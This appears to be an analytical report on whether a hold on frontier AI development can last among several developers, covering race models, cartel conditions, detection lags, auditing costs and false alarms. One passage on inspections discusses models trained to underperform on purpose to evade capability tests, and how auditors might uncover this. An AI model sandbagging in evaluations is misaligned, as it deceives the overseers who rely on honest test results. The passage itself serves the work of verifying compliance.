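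That 8.3% has three parts. Impatience for profit accounts for 0.25 percentage points, as it does under the common rule. Another 0.5 points arise because each developer counts the full benefit of finishing earlier but only the third of the danger that its own research creates. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership. In general, the hurdle is nr + k(n − 1)p, where n is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, k is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and p is the prize's share of everything at stake.

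In the model, two developers use 11% of their computing power for capability research, and the risk is 53%. With three developers, research rises to 50% and the risk to 75%. With four, research reaches 95%, the maximum because the other 5% goes to safety, and the risk is 81%. Adding a fifth developer changes neither figure.

The risk levels off because research can't take more than 95% of computing power, but the temptation to break a hold has no such limit. Gan's formula puts the hurdle at 5.0% for two developers, 12.5% for five and 23.6% for twenty. It grows two and a half times from two developers to five, then slightly less than doubles from five to twenty. A hold among twenty developers would have to overcome more pressure than one among five, but the difference is much too small to justify calling it hopeless.

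Even this increase depends on the assumption in Gan's main version that the total danger at any given speed is the same however many developers there are, so each of twenty is responsible for only a twentieth of it. Gan also tries a version in which every developer adds a fixed amount of danger. The hurdle is then 7.5% with two developers and peaks at 8.3% with three, before falling to 7.5% with five and 3.5% with twenty because each developer has a smaller chance of the prize. Each of the twenty would race less hard, but the overall risk from all of them would exceed 90% if the formula holds well beyond the five developers for which Gan checked it.

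The share of the excess risk attributed to competition for the commercial prize depends on the order of the calculation. A common rule would lengthen the 18 months to 69 and cut the risk from 75% to 6%. If speed stopped improving the odds of winning the prize, the risk would fall to 12%, which is 91% of the same reduction. If each developer first had to count all the danger it creates, removing the contest afterwards would account for only 39% of the reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%.

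These figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of how dangerous AI is. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. If the risk is below about 12%, developers would spend half their computing power on research even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%, though a race at full speed should be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind. People who think the danger is small should therefore expect developers to race even without a large prize for coming first.

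### One developer slowing down alone

Economists disagree about how rivals respond when one developer holds back. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one developer convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too. Gan finds a weaker effect. If one of three developers cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

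Whether developers slow down when a rival does also depends on how many there are. In Gan's model, if all n developers are moving at the same speed and one slows slightly, the others follow only if the prize is more than n(n − 2) times what each developer keeps without winning it. With two developers, that condition always holds. With five, the prize must be more than 15 times that amount, and with twenty, more than 360 times. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up if they can. Slowing down in the hope that others will follow is therefore most promising when there are only two developers.

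Audits that look only at safety work don't remove the pressure to race either. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for such audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, if every developer had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, racing developers would raise research to 75% of their computing power, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. If developers devoted the same share to safety but also had a common limit on research, the risk would be 4%.

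Under a common rule, the number of developers no longer appears in Gan's formula, because none of them can get ahead of the others. The same happens if they all publish every capability finding immediately. But this would be hard to combine with a hold, because it would also give the leaders' methods to followers that the hold does not yet cover.

### What the race models leave out

None of these results shows how many developers there can be before a hold fails. Armstrong and colleagues mention that agreements could move teams away from the equilibrium, but the teams in their model cannot make agreements. Gan assumes that the common rule binds everyone. Without enforcement, each developer would gain by speeding up again, because it would be accepting months of delay for a benefit of 0.25%, and it requires 8.3% to accept that delay.

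The race models also leave out inspection. Teams either get perfect information about their rivals without effort or get none, and no team can use information to punish cheating. Knowing more can therefore only change how hard teams race. Under a hold, the same knowledge could expose a breach in time for others to respond.

The developers in each model are also more alike than real ones. A disaster harms them all equally, and they agree on how likely it is. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between every pair of teams, although two companies in one country may mind losing to each other much less than two governments would.

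Most importantly, developers in these models choose only once. Real developers could watch each other for years and resume racing if a rival did, so breaking a hold might gain a developer only a short lead, depending on how quickly the others noticed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two developers who can change speed at any time. If neither is ahead, both can pause as long as their AI has not moved too far ahead of safety research.

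## When rivals can keep a hold out of self-interest

Developers may keep a hold voluntarily if breaking it would make them lose more profit once the race resumed than they could gain before the others noticed. Economists worked out the conditions for this by studying cartels, in which companies keep prices high even though each could earn more for a while by undercutting the others.

### How soon rivals must notice a breach

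*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, sets out the standard calculation. It depends on the discount factor, d, which is the value a company places on profit one period later, as a fraction of the value it places on the same profit now. If d is 0.98 a month, $100 next month is worth $98 today, and $100 in a year is worth about $78.

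Suppose n equal developers share a total profit of 1 each month, so each earns 1/n while the hold lasts. Earning 1 every month forever is worth 1 + d + d² + …, which equals 1/(1 − d). Keeping the hold is therefore worth 1/n times 1/(1 − d) to each developer.

A developer that breaches the hold takes the whole profit of 1 each month until the others find out, L months later. They respond with all-out competition, and from then on it earns nothing. Its L good months are worth (1 − d^L)/(1 − d). Keeping the hold is at least as profitable if 1/n is no less than 1 − d^L, which gives the cartel condition:

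d^L ≥ 1 − 1/n

With a monthly discount factor d of 0.98, a hold can last if the detection lag is at most about 34 months for two developers, 11 for five and 2.5 for twenty. The limit falls because each developer in a larger group has a smaller share to protect and more to take from the others.

Under the cartel condition, a hold gets gradually harder to keep as the number of developers grows, with no number at which it suddenly becomes impossible. Once there are more than a few developers, doubling their number roughly halves the time they have to notice a breach, so forty developers would have to notice one within about five weeks. Whether twenty is too many depends on whether anyone can reliably detect a breach within eleven weeks.

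### Which assumptions drive the result

The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the longest tolerable lag. The numbers outside the standard case are invented to illustrate the size of each effect.

| Assumption | Two developers | Five developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard case, d = 0.98 a month | 34 months | 11 months | 2.5 months |
| More patient developers, d = 0.9975 | 277 months | 89 months | 20 months |
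| Profits grow by 1% a month | 68 months | 22 months | 5 months |
| 1% chance each month that an outsider takes over the market | 23 months | 7 months | 1.7 months |
| The breaker keeps a tenth of the total profit after detection | 29 months | 6 months | no lag is short enough |
| A breach only doubles the breaker's profit | 34 months | 34 months | 34 months |

More patient developers can tolerate longer lags, and the tolerable lag grows in the same proportion however many developers there are. Gan assumes that developers discount profit by only 0.25% a month, and at that rate even twenty developers could tolerate a lag of 20 months. Two developers can tolerate a lag 13.5 times as long as twenty can, whatever the discount rate.

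Market growth, like patience, makes a hold easier to keep because it makes future profits larger compared with today's. Ivaldi and colleagues warn that this assumes a fixed number of companies, and that growing markets tend to attract new ones. An outsider that could take over the market makes a hold harder to keep, because developers have less to lose by breaking a hold that may not last anyway. Trailing developers that a hold doesn't cover therefore weaken it even before they reach the capability level where the others have stopped.

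The assumption that a developer that breaks the hold ends up with nothing matters most in large groups. A developer that used its undetected months to build a lasting lead would still earn something after the race resumed. If it expected to earn more than its share of the profit under the hold, it would breach even if the others noticed immediately. That share is only 5% of the total with twenty equal developers, compared with half when there are two. Similarly, the company with the lowest costs is the hardest to discipline in a cartel because it can still make money in a price war.

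The number of developers is also a poor guide to whether a hold will last when their market shares are unequal. If a developer that breaks the hold can take the whole market, a developer with share s keeps the hold only if d^L is at least 1 − s. The smallest developer therefore determines how quickly they must all detect a breach. Five developers, one of which has only 5% of the market, need to detect a breach as quickly as twenty equal ones.

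In the standard case, the number of developers matters only because a developer that breaks the hold can take everyone else's profit. If a breach only doubled the developer's own profit, the tolerable lag would be 34 months however many developers there were. A cartel member can take the whole market by cutting its price slightly, but a developer would need a much better model, and it couldn't sell that model without revealing the breach. It could secretly use the model to speed up its research, but the profit from that would come later.

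A hold is also harder to sustain when rivals have fewer chances to respond to each other. The US government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion between suppliers. Larger, less frequent contracts give each supplier more to gain from undercutting the others and more time before they can retaliate. A hold would be hard to sustain for the same reasons if a single secret training run could produce a large jump in capability.

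Developers may fail to keep a hold even when the condition is met. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that theory can identify which arrangements could last but can't predict whether companies will settle on one. They think larger groups probably find it harder to reach an agreement, but they found little research on this. That is one reason to look at laboratory experiments as well.

### When a disaster would hurt the breaker too

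The cartel condition leaves out the reason for having a hold, which is that a breach might cause a disaster that destroys everyone's profits, including the breaker's. Suppose every developer believes that a breach has a 50% chance of causing such a disaster before it earns anything. Two developers could then tolerate any lag, because winning the whole market half the time is worth no more than keeping half of it for certain. The longest tolerable lag would be about 25 months for five developers and about five months for twenty. The danger deters developers less in a large group because each has less to lose.

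*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that share this danger and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety research. Pacing in this model means advancing together with safety research, which amounts to a hold whose level keeps rising.

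The outcome depends on the hazard that racing creates, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by 16% and lowers its rival's by 8%. Suppose also that safety research advances at half the maximum speed, so a firm that paces gives up half of the progress it could make each year.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows 4 percentage points a year faster, which is half the difference between 16% and 8%. When the hazard is below 4% a year, both firms find racing worth the danger. Neither will agree to pace forever, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. If the firms also discount the future heavily enough, no system of threats and promises can stop them from racing.

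When the hazard is above 8% a year, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. A leader that slows to the speed of safety research gives up half of its 16% growth, or 8% a year, but avoids the danger until its rival catches up. It would slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Pacing is then an equilibrium and can last.

Between 4% and 8%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone, because a rival that kept racing would take its lead. Each firm can support pacing by threatening to race forever if the other races. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

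In general, the lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum development speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the danger grows as capability moves further ahead of safety, the model uses the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

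Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less progress. If safety research advanced at three-quarters of the maximum speed in the example, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%. Greater danger also makes pacing easier, if the firms recognise it. A hold that depends on self-interest is therefore least likely to work between firms that consider AI fairly safe, even if outsiders disagree.

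If one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to wait while the other catches up. Waiting can benefit the leader if both firms then pace, but not if the follower keeps racing. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a leader that waits for a rival committed to racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, and that small loss is enough to make it race. A leader whose models are already far ahead of safety research won't wait, because it would lose too much growth and remain in danger for too long.

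### Models that rivals cannot see

Firms in the basic version of the model see each other's progress immediately. In another version, they see a new AI model only when its developer releases it, after a fixed lag. A firm that starts racing in secret can then build a lead before its rival responds. If the lag is a year and safety research moves at half speed, the lead equals six months of racing, and the firm keeps it even after the rival starts racing.

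When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails no matter how short the lag is. When it is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag, and the paper gives an equation for it. The figures below apply that equation to the example above, assuming that both firms discount profit by about 2% a month and that the hazard stays constant whenever capability is ahead of safety.

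| Hazard from racing | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| below 4% a year | no pacing, even with a short lag |
| 4.5% a year | 8 months |
| 5% a year | 17 months |
| 6% a year | 40 months |
| 7% a year | 79 months |
| above 8% a year | any lag |

The tolerable lag is therefore very sensitive to how dangerous the firms think racing is. Raising the hazard from 4.5% to 6% has a larger effect than cutting the number of developers from five to two does in the cartel condition. Embedded evaluators could make up for a lower hazard by shortening the actual lag.

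The paper covers only two firms, but its equations extend to more if the danger still depends only on the most advanced firm. The tolerable lag then depends on how much a firm loses when all its rivals advance. If that total stays at 8% a year, the tolerable lag is the same for twenty firms as for two. If a third firm added another 8% to the loss, the tolerable lag at a hazard of 5% would rise from 17 months to 45, because retaliation by two rivals would hurt a firm that broke the hold more than retaliation by one. This is the opposite of the cartel result, and it depends on the assumption that a secret lead raises a firm's profit by the same percentage however many rivals it has.

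### Two countries that choose only once

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches related conclusions about two states that each choose once between racing for superintelligence and pausing. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Whether the states race or pause depends mainly on how bad each thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

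If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses without needing assurance that the other will. If they care about it too little, they race. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. This case resembles the middle region in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

The states can also make different choices. The leader pauses because it expects to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the other state races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to overtake. More followers would probably make this outcome more common, since only one of them has to race.

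Roussel and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that rivals have the strongest reason to race when they are almost level. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, level firms can both limit their pace, mostly because each can respond if the other races. Level developers may therefore be the best or the worst candidates for a hold, depending on how quickly each would notice the other's breach.

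Both papers model only two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated in a few places, but their result doesn't show what would happen among five or twenty independent developers.

### How far rivals go when they can see each other stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines how far two firms will push a dangerous technology before they stop. Both start out racing, and a firm that stops cannot restart. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both firms have stopped. Both then keep earning from what they have built.

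Each firm compares the growth in profit from a little more capability with the hazard of going further. At first the growth is larger, but eventually the hazard overtakes it. Fudenberg and Koh define a ceiling as the first level at which a firm would rather stop than continue, assuming its rival's technology stays where it is. If firms can immediately see when a rival stops, the technology doesn't rise above this ceiling in any equilibrium.

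Suppose both firms have reached the ceiling. If one stops, the other has no reason to go on alone and stops too. Each firm knows this, so it can end the race by stopping first.

In a footnote, Fudenberg and Koh extend the argument to any number of firms. The last of 20 firms would stop at the ceiling if the other 19 had stopped. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it also stops, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first. Firms in a group of any size can therefore coordinate if they observe each other fully and immediately, as long as every firm follows this reasoning and trusts the others to follow it.

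The ceiling still rises with the number of firms. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, two firms compete for shares of a prize. A firm's own progress increases the prize it can share in at rate b, and c measures how strongly a technical lead increases its share. The hazard starts at h and grows at rate k. Fudenberg and Koh solve only the two-firm case, but their setup extends easily to n firms.

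When n firms are level, each has a share of 1/n. A small advance raises a firm's profit at the rate b + c(1 − 1/n), because it can win customers only from the part of the market that it doesn't already have. At capability t the hazard is h × e^(kt). Setting the two equal gives the ceiling:

t = (1/k) × log[(b + c(1 − 1/n))/h]

The table uses b = 0.3, c = 1, k = 0.4 and h = 0.2. Capability is measured by the time a firm spends racing. The last column is the total hazard on the way to the ceiling.

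| Number of firms | Ceiling | Chance of disaster before all firms stop at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 5 | 4.3 | 89% |
| 20 | 4.6 | 93% |

The largest step by far is from one firm to two. A single firm has no rival to take customers from, so it stops when the hazard exceeds the growth of the prize alone. A second firm adds competition for market share. With more firms, each has more of the market left to win, but never more than 100%. Even with unlimited firms, the ceiling would be only 4.7.

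A weaker contest lowers the maximum risk for any number of firms. If c is 0.1 instead of 1, the chance of disaster is 22% for one firm, 31% for two, 36% for five and 39% for twenty. Going from twenty firms to two at this lower c would reduce the risk by 8 percentage points, which is less than the reduction from weakening the contest among twenty.

Firms may stop below the ceiling. For two firms with the original numbers, Fudenberg and Koh's method gives a lower limit of about 1.9, but in the equilibrium they compute for these settings, both firms reach the ceiling. Seeing each other clearly lets the firms stop together, but not necessarily at a safe level. A hold at a lower level would need something else, such as a credible threat to resume racing or an outside penalty.

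### When news of a stop arrives late

Stopping first is risky if the rival learns of it only after a delay. The firm that stops makes no further progress while its rival continues to advance, and disaster remains possible until the rival learns of the stop and stops too. If the average delay is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium in which disaster is certain, although equilibria in which both firms stop remain possible.

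If one unit of time is a year, racing in Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example raises a firm's profit by 50% a year and lowers its rival's by 25%. The firms discount future profit by 10% a year, and the hazard is high enough that disaster would be expected within about a year of racing. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. With a hazard 40% lower, that threshold would be about seven years. Both delays are much longer than most of those the cartel condition allows, because every firm in this example already wants to stop if the others do.

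With faster news, every equilibrium in the example ends with the firms stopping, but each firm would prefer to stop second. The firm that waits gains a little by racing after the other has stopped. This advantage shrinks as news travels faster, so firms wait less time before stopping. If the news delay is short enough, the distance firms go beyond the ceiling is, on average, roughly proportional to that delay.

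Fudenberg and Koh don't solve the version with delayed observation for more than two firms, but a rough calculation suggests why the number of firms could matter more there than when firms observe each other immediately. Suppose each firm waits to see the one before it stop, and the news takes three months to arrive. Two firms would then take three months to stop, five would take a year (four delays), and twenty would take almost five years (19 delays). Agreeing on a stopping date would avoid these delays, but each firm would still have to believe that its rivals were willing to stop.

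The ceiling depends on two further assumptions that don't fit a hold well. The first is that the danger ends when development stops. A hold leaves existing models in use, and some of the danger may come from using them. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the danger remains, firms stop only when the hazard is growing fast enough, however high it already is. A firm that faces a serious risk even if it stops has less future profit to protect.

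This can remove the ceiling altogether. With the numbers in the table above and a discount rate of 0.1, a single firm would still stop at about 1.0, but two or more firms would have no ceiling, because the gain from advancing would always outweigh the additional danger.

The other assumption is that stopping is permanent, but developers expect to lift a hold. If they can start again, the threat of renewed racing can persuade them to stop well below the ceiling, which is how pacing works in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. But similar threats can also keep them racing beyond the ceiling.

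### Why the cartel and ceiling results differ

Going from five developers to twenty cuts the tolerable lag by more than three-quarters under the cartel condition. In the ceiling calculation, the same change raises the ceiling by only 7%. The effects differ mainly because a developer that breaks the hold gains different amounts in the two models.

A firm that breaks a cartel takes the entire market, so the temptation grows in proportion to the number of developers. Its profit doubles if there are two and rises twentyfold if there are twenty. A firm at the ceiling, by contrast, considers only a small advance, which wins it a few extra customers. If a disaster happens, it loses everything it has, whatever its size, so a firm with 5% of the market weighs its percentage gain against the same hazard as a firm with half. The percentage gain from a small advance is never more than b + c, however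 many rivals there are.

The two results can be combined if a breaker can build up a limited lead. The next table uses the cartel condition with d at 0.98 a month, but takes the breaker's share from the formula in the contest example, with c = 1. It assumes the breaker has the stated lead until it is detected and earns nothing afterwards.

| What the breaker gains | Two developers | Five developers | Twenty developers |
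|---|---|---|---|
| A lead of 1 unit | 57 months | 34 months | 25 months |
| A lead of 3 units | 37 months | 14 months | 5 months |
| The whole market | 34 months | 11 months | 2.5 months |

A lead of one unit raises the breaker's market share from 50% to 73% with two developers, and from 5% to 12.5% with twenty. The group of twenty has to notice the breach sooner, but it still has more than two years. With a lead of three units, the breaker among twenty developers takes just over half of the market, and the group has to notice within five months.

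A hold among twenty developers can be reasonably stable if a secret breach gains little, but very fragile if a breach can win the market. The longer a breach goes undetected, the further ahead the developer can get. Slow detection does the most damage in large groups, where a big lead multiplies the breaker's market share many times.

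## How the cost and accuracy of monitoring change with the number of developers

Who does the checking partly determines how soon others learn of a breach, and largely determines how steeply the cost of monitoring rises with the number of developers. If 20 developers all check each other, they need 190 arrangements, one for each pair, while a central inspector needs only 20.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best guide to what one inspection takes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The table is based on the assumption that monitoring one developer all year would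 take a team of the same size.

| | Two developers | Five developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, if every developer checks every other | 5 | 50 | 950 |
| Inspectors, if a central body checks them all | 5 | 12.5 | 50 |
| Rival teams inside each developer, if they check each other | 1 | 4 | 19 |

Both designs need the same number of people when there are two developers, but with twenty, mutual checking needs 19 times as many as the other design. If an inspector costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), each of the twenty developers would still pay only about $24 million a year, which is not much for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

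Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to mutual checking than money. If each visiting team had a 1% chance of leaking something important in a year, a developer's chance of at least one leak would be 1% in a group of two, 4% in a group of five and 17% in a group of twenty. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that sharing detailed information privately with competitors is very hard, socially and legally, and that attempts at a private scheme between AI companies have run into great difficulty.

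A central inspector would expose each developer to only one outside team. But it would also hold every developer's secrets, so a thief could get them all by breaking into one organisation.

### Costs that don't depend on the number of developers

Some monitoring costs are the same however many developers there are, such as those of writing the standards, building the testing tools and training the inspectors. Other costs depend on the number of data centres and the computing power inside them. Checking 100 data centres takes about the same amount of work whether two developers own 50 each or twenty own five each.

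As an invented example, suppose the common work costs 20 units a year, each data centre adds half a unit, and each developer adds one unit for testing its models and interviewing its staff. With 100 data centres, the total is 72 units for two developers, 75 for five and 90 for twenty. Monitoring ten times as many developers costs only 25% more, and the cost per developer falls from 36 units to 4.5. The total would rise faster if new developers built their own data centres instead of sharing out the existing ones.

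This sum leaves out how often inspectors must inspect each developer. In the standard cartel case, two developers can tolerate a detection lag of up to 34 months, five can tolerate 11 months, and twenty only 2.5 months. Suppose each inspection takes one team eleven weeks, as METR's did, and teams move from developer to developer. Inspecting every developer within those lags would take about a seventh of one team's time for two developers, slightly more than one team for five, and twenty teams for twenty.

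A central inspector's staff would then grow roughly with the square of the number of developers, because inspectors would have to visit more developers and visit each one more often. Twenty teams would still total only about 50 people. Continuous records of computing use would also reduce the effect, since inspectors could notice something odd between visits.

### One auditor or many

A shared auditor applies the same tests to every developer, so its findings about which developers are below the limit are comparable. METR did something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one,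 which the companies had no right to veto.

The exercise covered companies' internal activities without waiting for a product release, and inspections under a hold would have to do the same.

But METR depended on the companies' goodwill. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the exercise without the public learning of it. Companies could also remove non-public details from the public report. METR tried not to invite comparisons between them, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. An inspector enforcing a hold would have to compare developers and name any that had gone over the limit, so its access couldn't depend on their goodwill. Losing access to one developer does less damage when there are more of them. An auditor would lose half its work if there were two developers, but only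 5% if there were twenty.

The main objection to a shared auditor is that developers would pick different ones. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each company should have an independent external auditor or evaluator. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the controls the article lists do not include a common auditor. Anthropic has chosen METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to others. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. That rules out one conflict of interest, but a developer that chooses its own auditor can still look for a lenient one.

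With separate auditors, each developer also has to decide whether to trust the auditors its rivals chose. It would make one such decision in a group of two, four in a group of five and 19 in a group of twenty. As when developers check each other in pairs, the burden on each developer would grow with the size of the group, but the difficulty would be trust instead of staff. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can tell which evaluators are too friendly to developers.

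Governments could also limit the choice. President Trump has said he is considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but he named no members. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could certify auditors, much as governments approve the organisations that inspect ships. It also proposes that several independent assessors each judge every company's risk, and that the government combine their estimates using the same weights for every company. With three assessors, 2, 5 or 20 developers would require 6, 15 or 60 assessments, so the work still rises only in proportion to the number of developers.

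The AI Futures Project expects choosing auditors to be harder for the United States and China together than for the US government alone. The two countries might therefore end up with two auditors, even though one government could require twenty companies to use the same one.

### What an inspector would check at one developer

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), an overview of how states could check each other's large-scale AI work, divides verification into two parts. An inspector has to confirm that the computing a developer declares follows the rules, and that the developer isn't doing more in secret. At a single developer, this means checking computing use, training runs, internal models and what the staff know.

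Every breach uses chips, so the inspector needs to account for what the chips are doing. If a data centre draws enough electricity to keep 100,000 chips busy, and the declared work needs only 90,000, the developer has to explain the other 10,000. The inspector can also repeat part of a declared training run on trusted equipment and see whether the results match. This guards against a developer that declares a small, permitted run while carrying out a larger one.

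Testing internal models shows whether any of them is above the held level, unless the developer has trained a model to do badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect such training. They could train the model a little further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability, and have AI systems search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance. The auditors can erase the AI systems' memory afterwards, so the systems don't retain any secrets.

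Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal things that the records omit. But Baker and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are. The table summarises their judgement of six methods, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Method | How it works | State of readiness in 2025 |
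|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep a record of what they compute | Some versions are common, but using them for verification poses unsolved problems |
| Network taps | Devices read the data that passes between chips | Inspectors could add them to existing chips, but technical and security problems remain |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show how much computing took place | Unsolved technical problems |
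| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches confidentially | Ready to use |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the developer's cooperation | Precedents exist, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

The methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Their overview covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it offers little help with breaches that need far less computing power.

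*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly concludes that states cannot verify rules about computing in data centres today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They would need special equipment in every data centre, plus a neutral data centre, inspected by both sides, where they could run checks without revealing secrets. The paper makes cautious assumptions, for example that developers can train a large model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to visit small sites too.

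Both studies deal with states, which can tamper with equipment and put far more resources than a company into hiding a project. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors with government backing should be enough for American companies, which are unlikely to tamper physically with their own data centres. Twenty companies in one country may therefore be easier to monitor than two rival governments.

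### What METR's access to Anthropic revealed

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The data Anthropic supplied included figures on both stages of training and the computing power used for each, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR list quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. However, it could not freely examine Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

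METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Internal data on the scores of unreleased models made it untenable to argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at released models could still have argued this.

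Access also let METR disagree with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An inspector enforcing a hold would have to make the same kind of judgement about whether a model that nobody outside the developer has seen is past an agreed level.

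Other developers could not check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence. Under a hold, an inspector could likewise publish a verdict without the evidence, but rivals would have to take the verdict on trust.

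Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a strong argument against having developers inspect each other, because the inspectors would work for those other developers.

### How false alarms add up

Even with good access, a monitor may not get a clear answer. Bot Mutiny reported that METR's main estimate had Anthropic's scores rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If a rule had limited Anthropic to 1.5 times its earlier rate, whether the company had broken it would have depended on which analysis was used.

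Suppose an inspector checks every developer once a month, and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a breach. If the errors are independent, the chance that n compliant developers all get through a year without a false alarm is 0.99^(12n).

| | Two developers | Five developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | 21% | 45% | 91% |
| Average time until the first false alarm | 50 months | 20 months | 5.5 months |

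If any finding of breach ended the hold, a hold among twenty developers would last less than six months on average, even if all of them complied.

False alarms become more frequent as the number of developers grows, but the share of alarms that are genuine stays the same. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of breaching the hold in a given year. Suppose also that the inspector catches 80% of breaches and raises an average of 0.12 false alarms per developer a year. Each developer then produces an average of 0.016 genuine alarms a year, so about 12% of alarms are genuine, whatever the size of the group. If developers treat each alarm as near-certain proof of a breach, a group of twenty would wrongly conclude that someone had breached the hold ten times as often as a group of two.

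The errors may not be independent, especially with a central inspector. If all the developers adopt a new training method that a test misreads, the inspector could wrongly accuse them all in the same month. Shared errors make a false alarm in any given month less likely than the table shows, but a false alarm involving several developers at once would be more likely to end the hold.

A larger group of developers makes accurate monitoring easier in one respect, because it gives the inspector a better idea of what is normal. With only two developers, an unusual figure at one may mean a breach or just a different way of working. With twenty, the inspector can check whether any of the other nineteen have produced similar figures without a breach.

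### What stricter tests miss

The inspector can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence. For example, it might measure unexplained computing use, which varies from month to month even at a compliant developer. If the readings follow a bell curve, an alarm set at 1.96 standard deviations (the usual size of the variation) above normal would flag a compliant developer in 2.5% of months. Raising the threshold to 2.81 would reduce that to 0.25%.

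Suppose the developers will accept a 5% monthly chance of a false alarm somewhere in the group. The inspector has to divide that 5% among them, so the threshold for raising an alarm rises with the number of developers, and more breaches fall below it.

| | Two developers | Five developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms allowed per developer each month | 2.5% | 1% | 0.25% |
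| Threshold, in standard deviations above normal | 1.96 | 2.33 | 2.81 |
| Monthly chance of detecting a large breach (3 standard deviations) | 85% | 75% | 58% |
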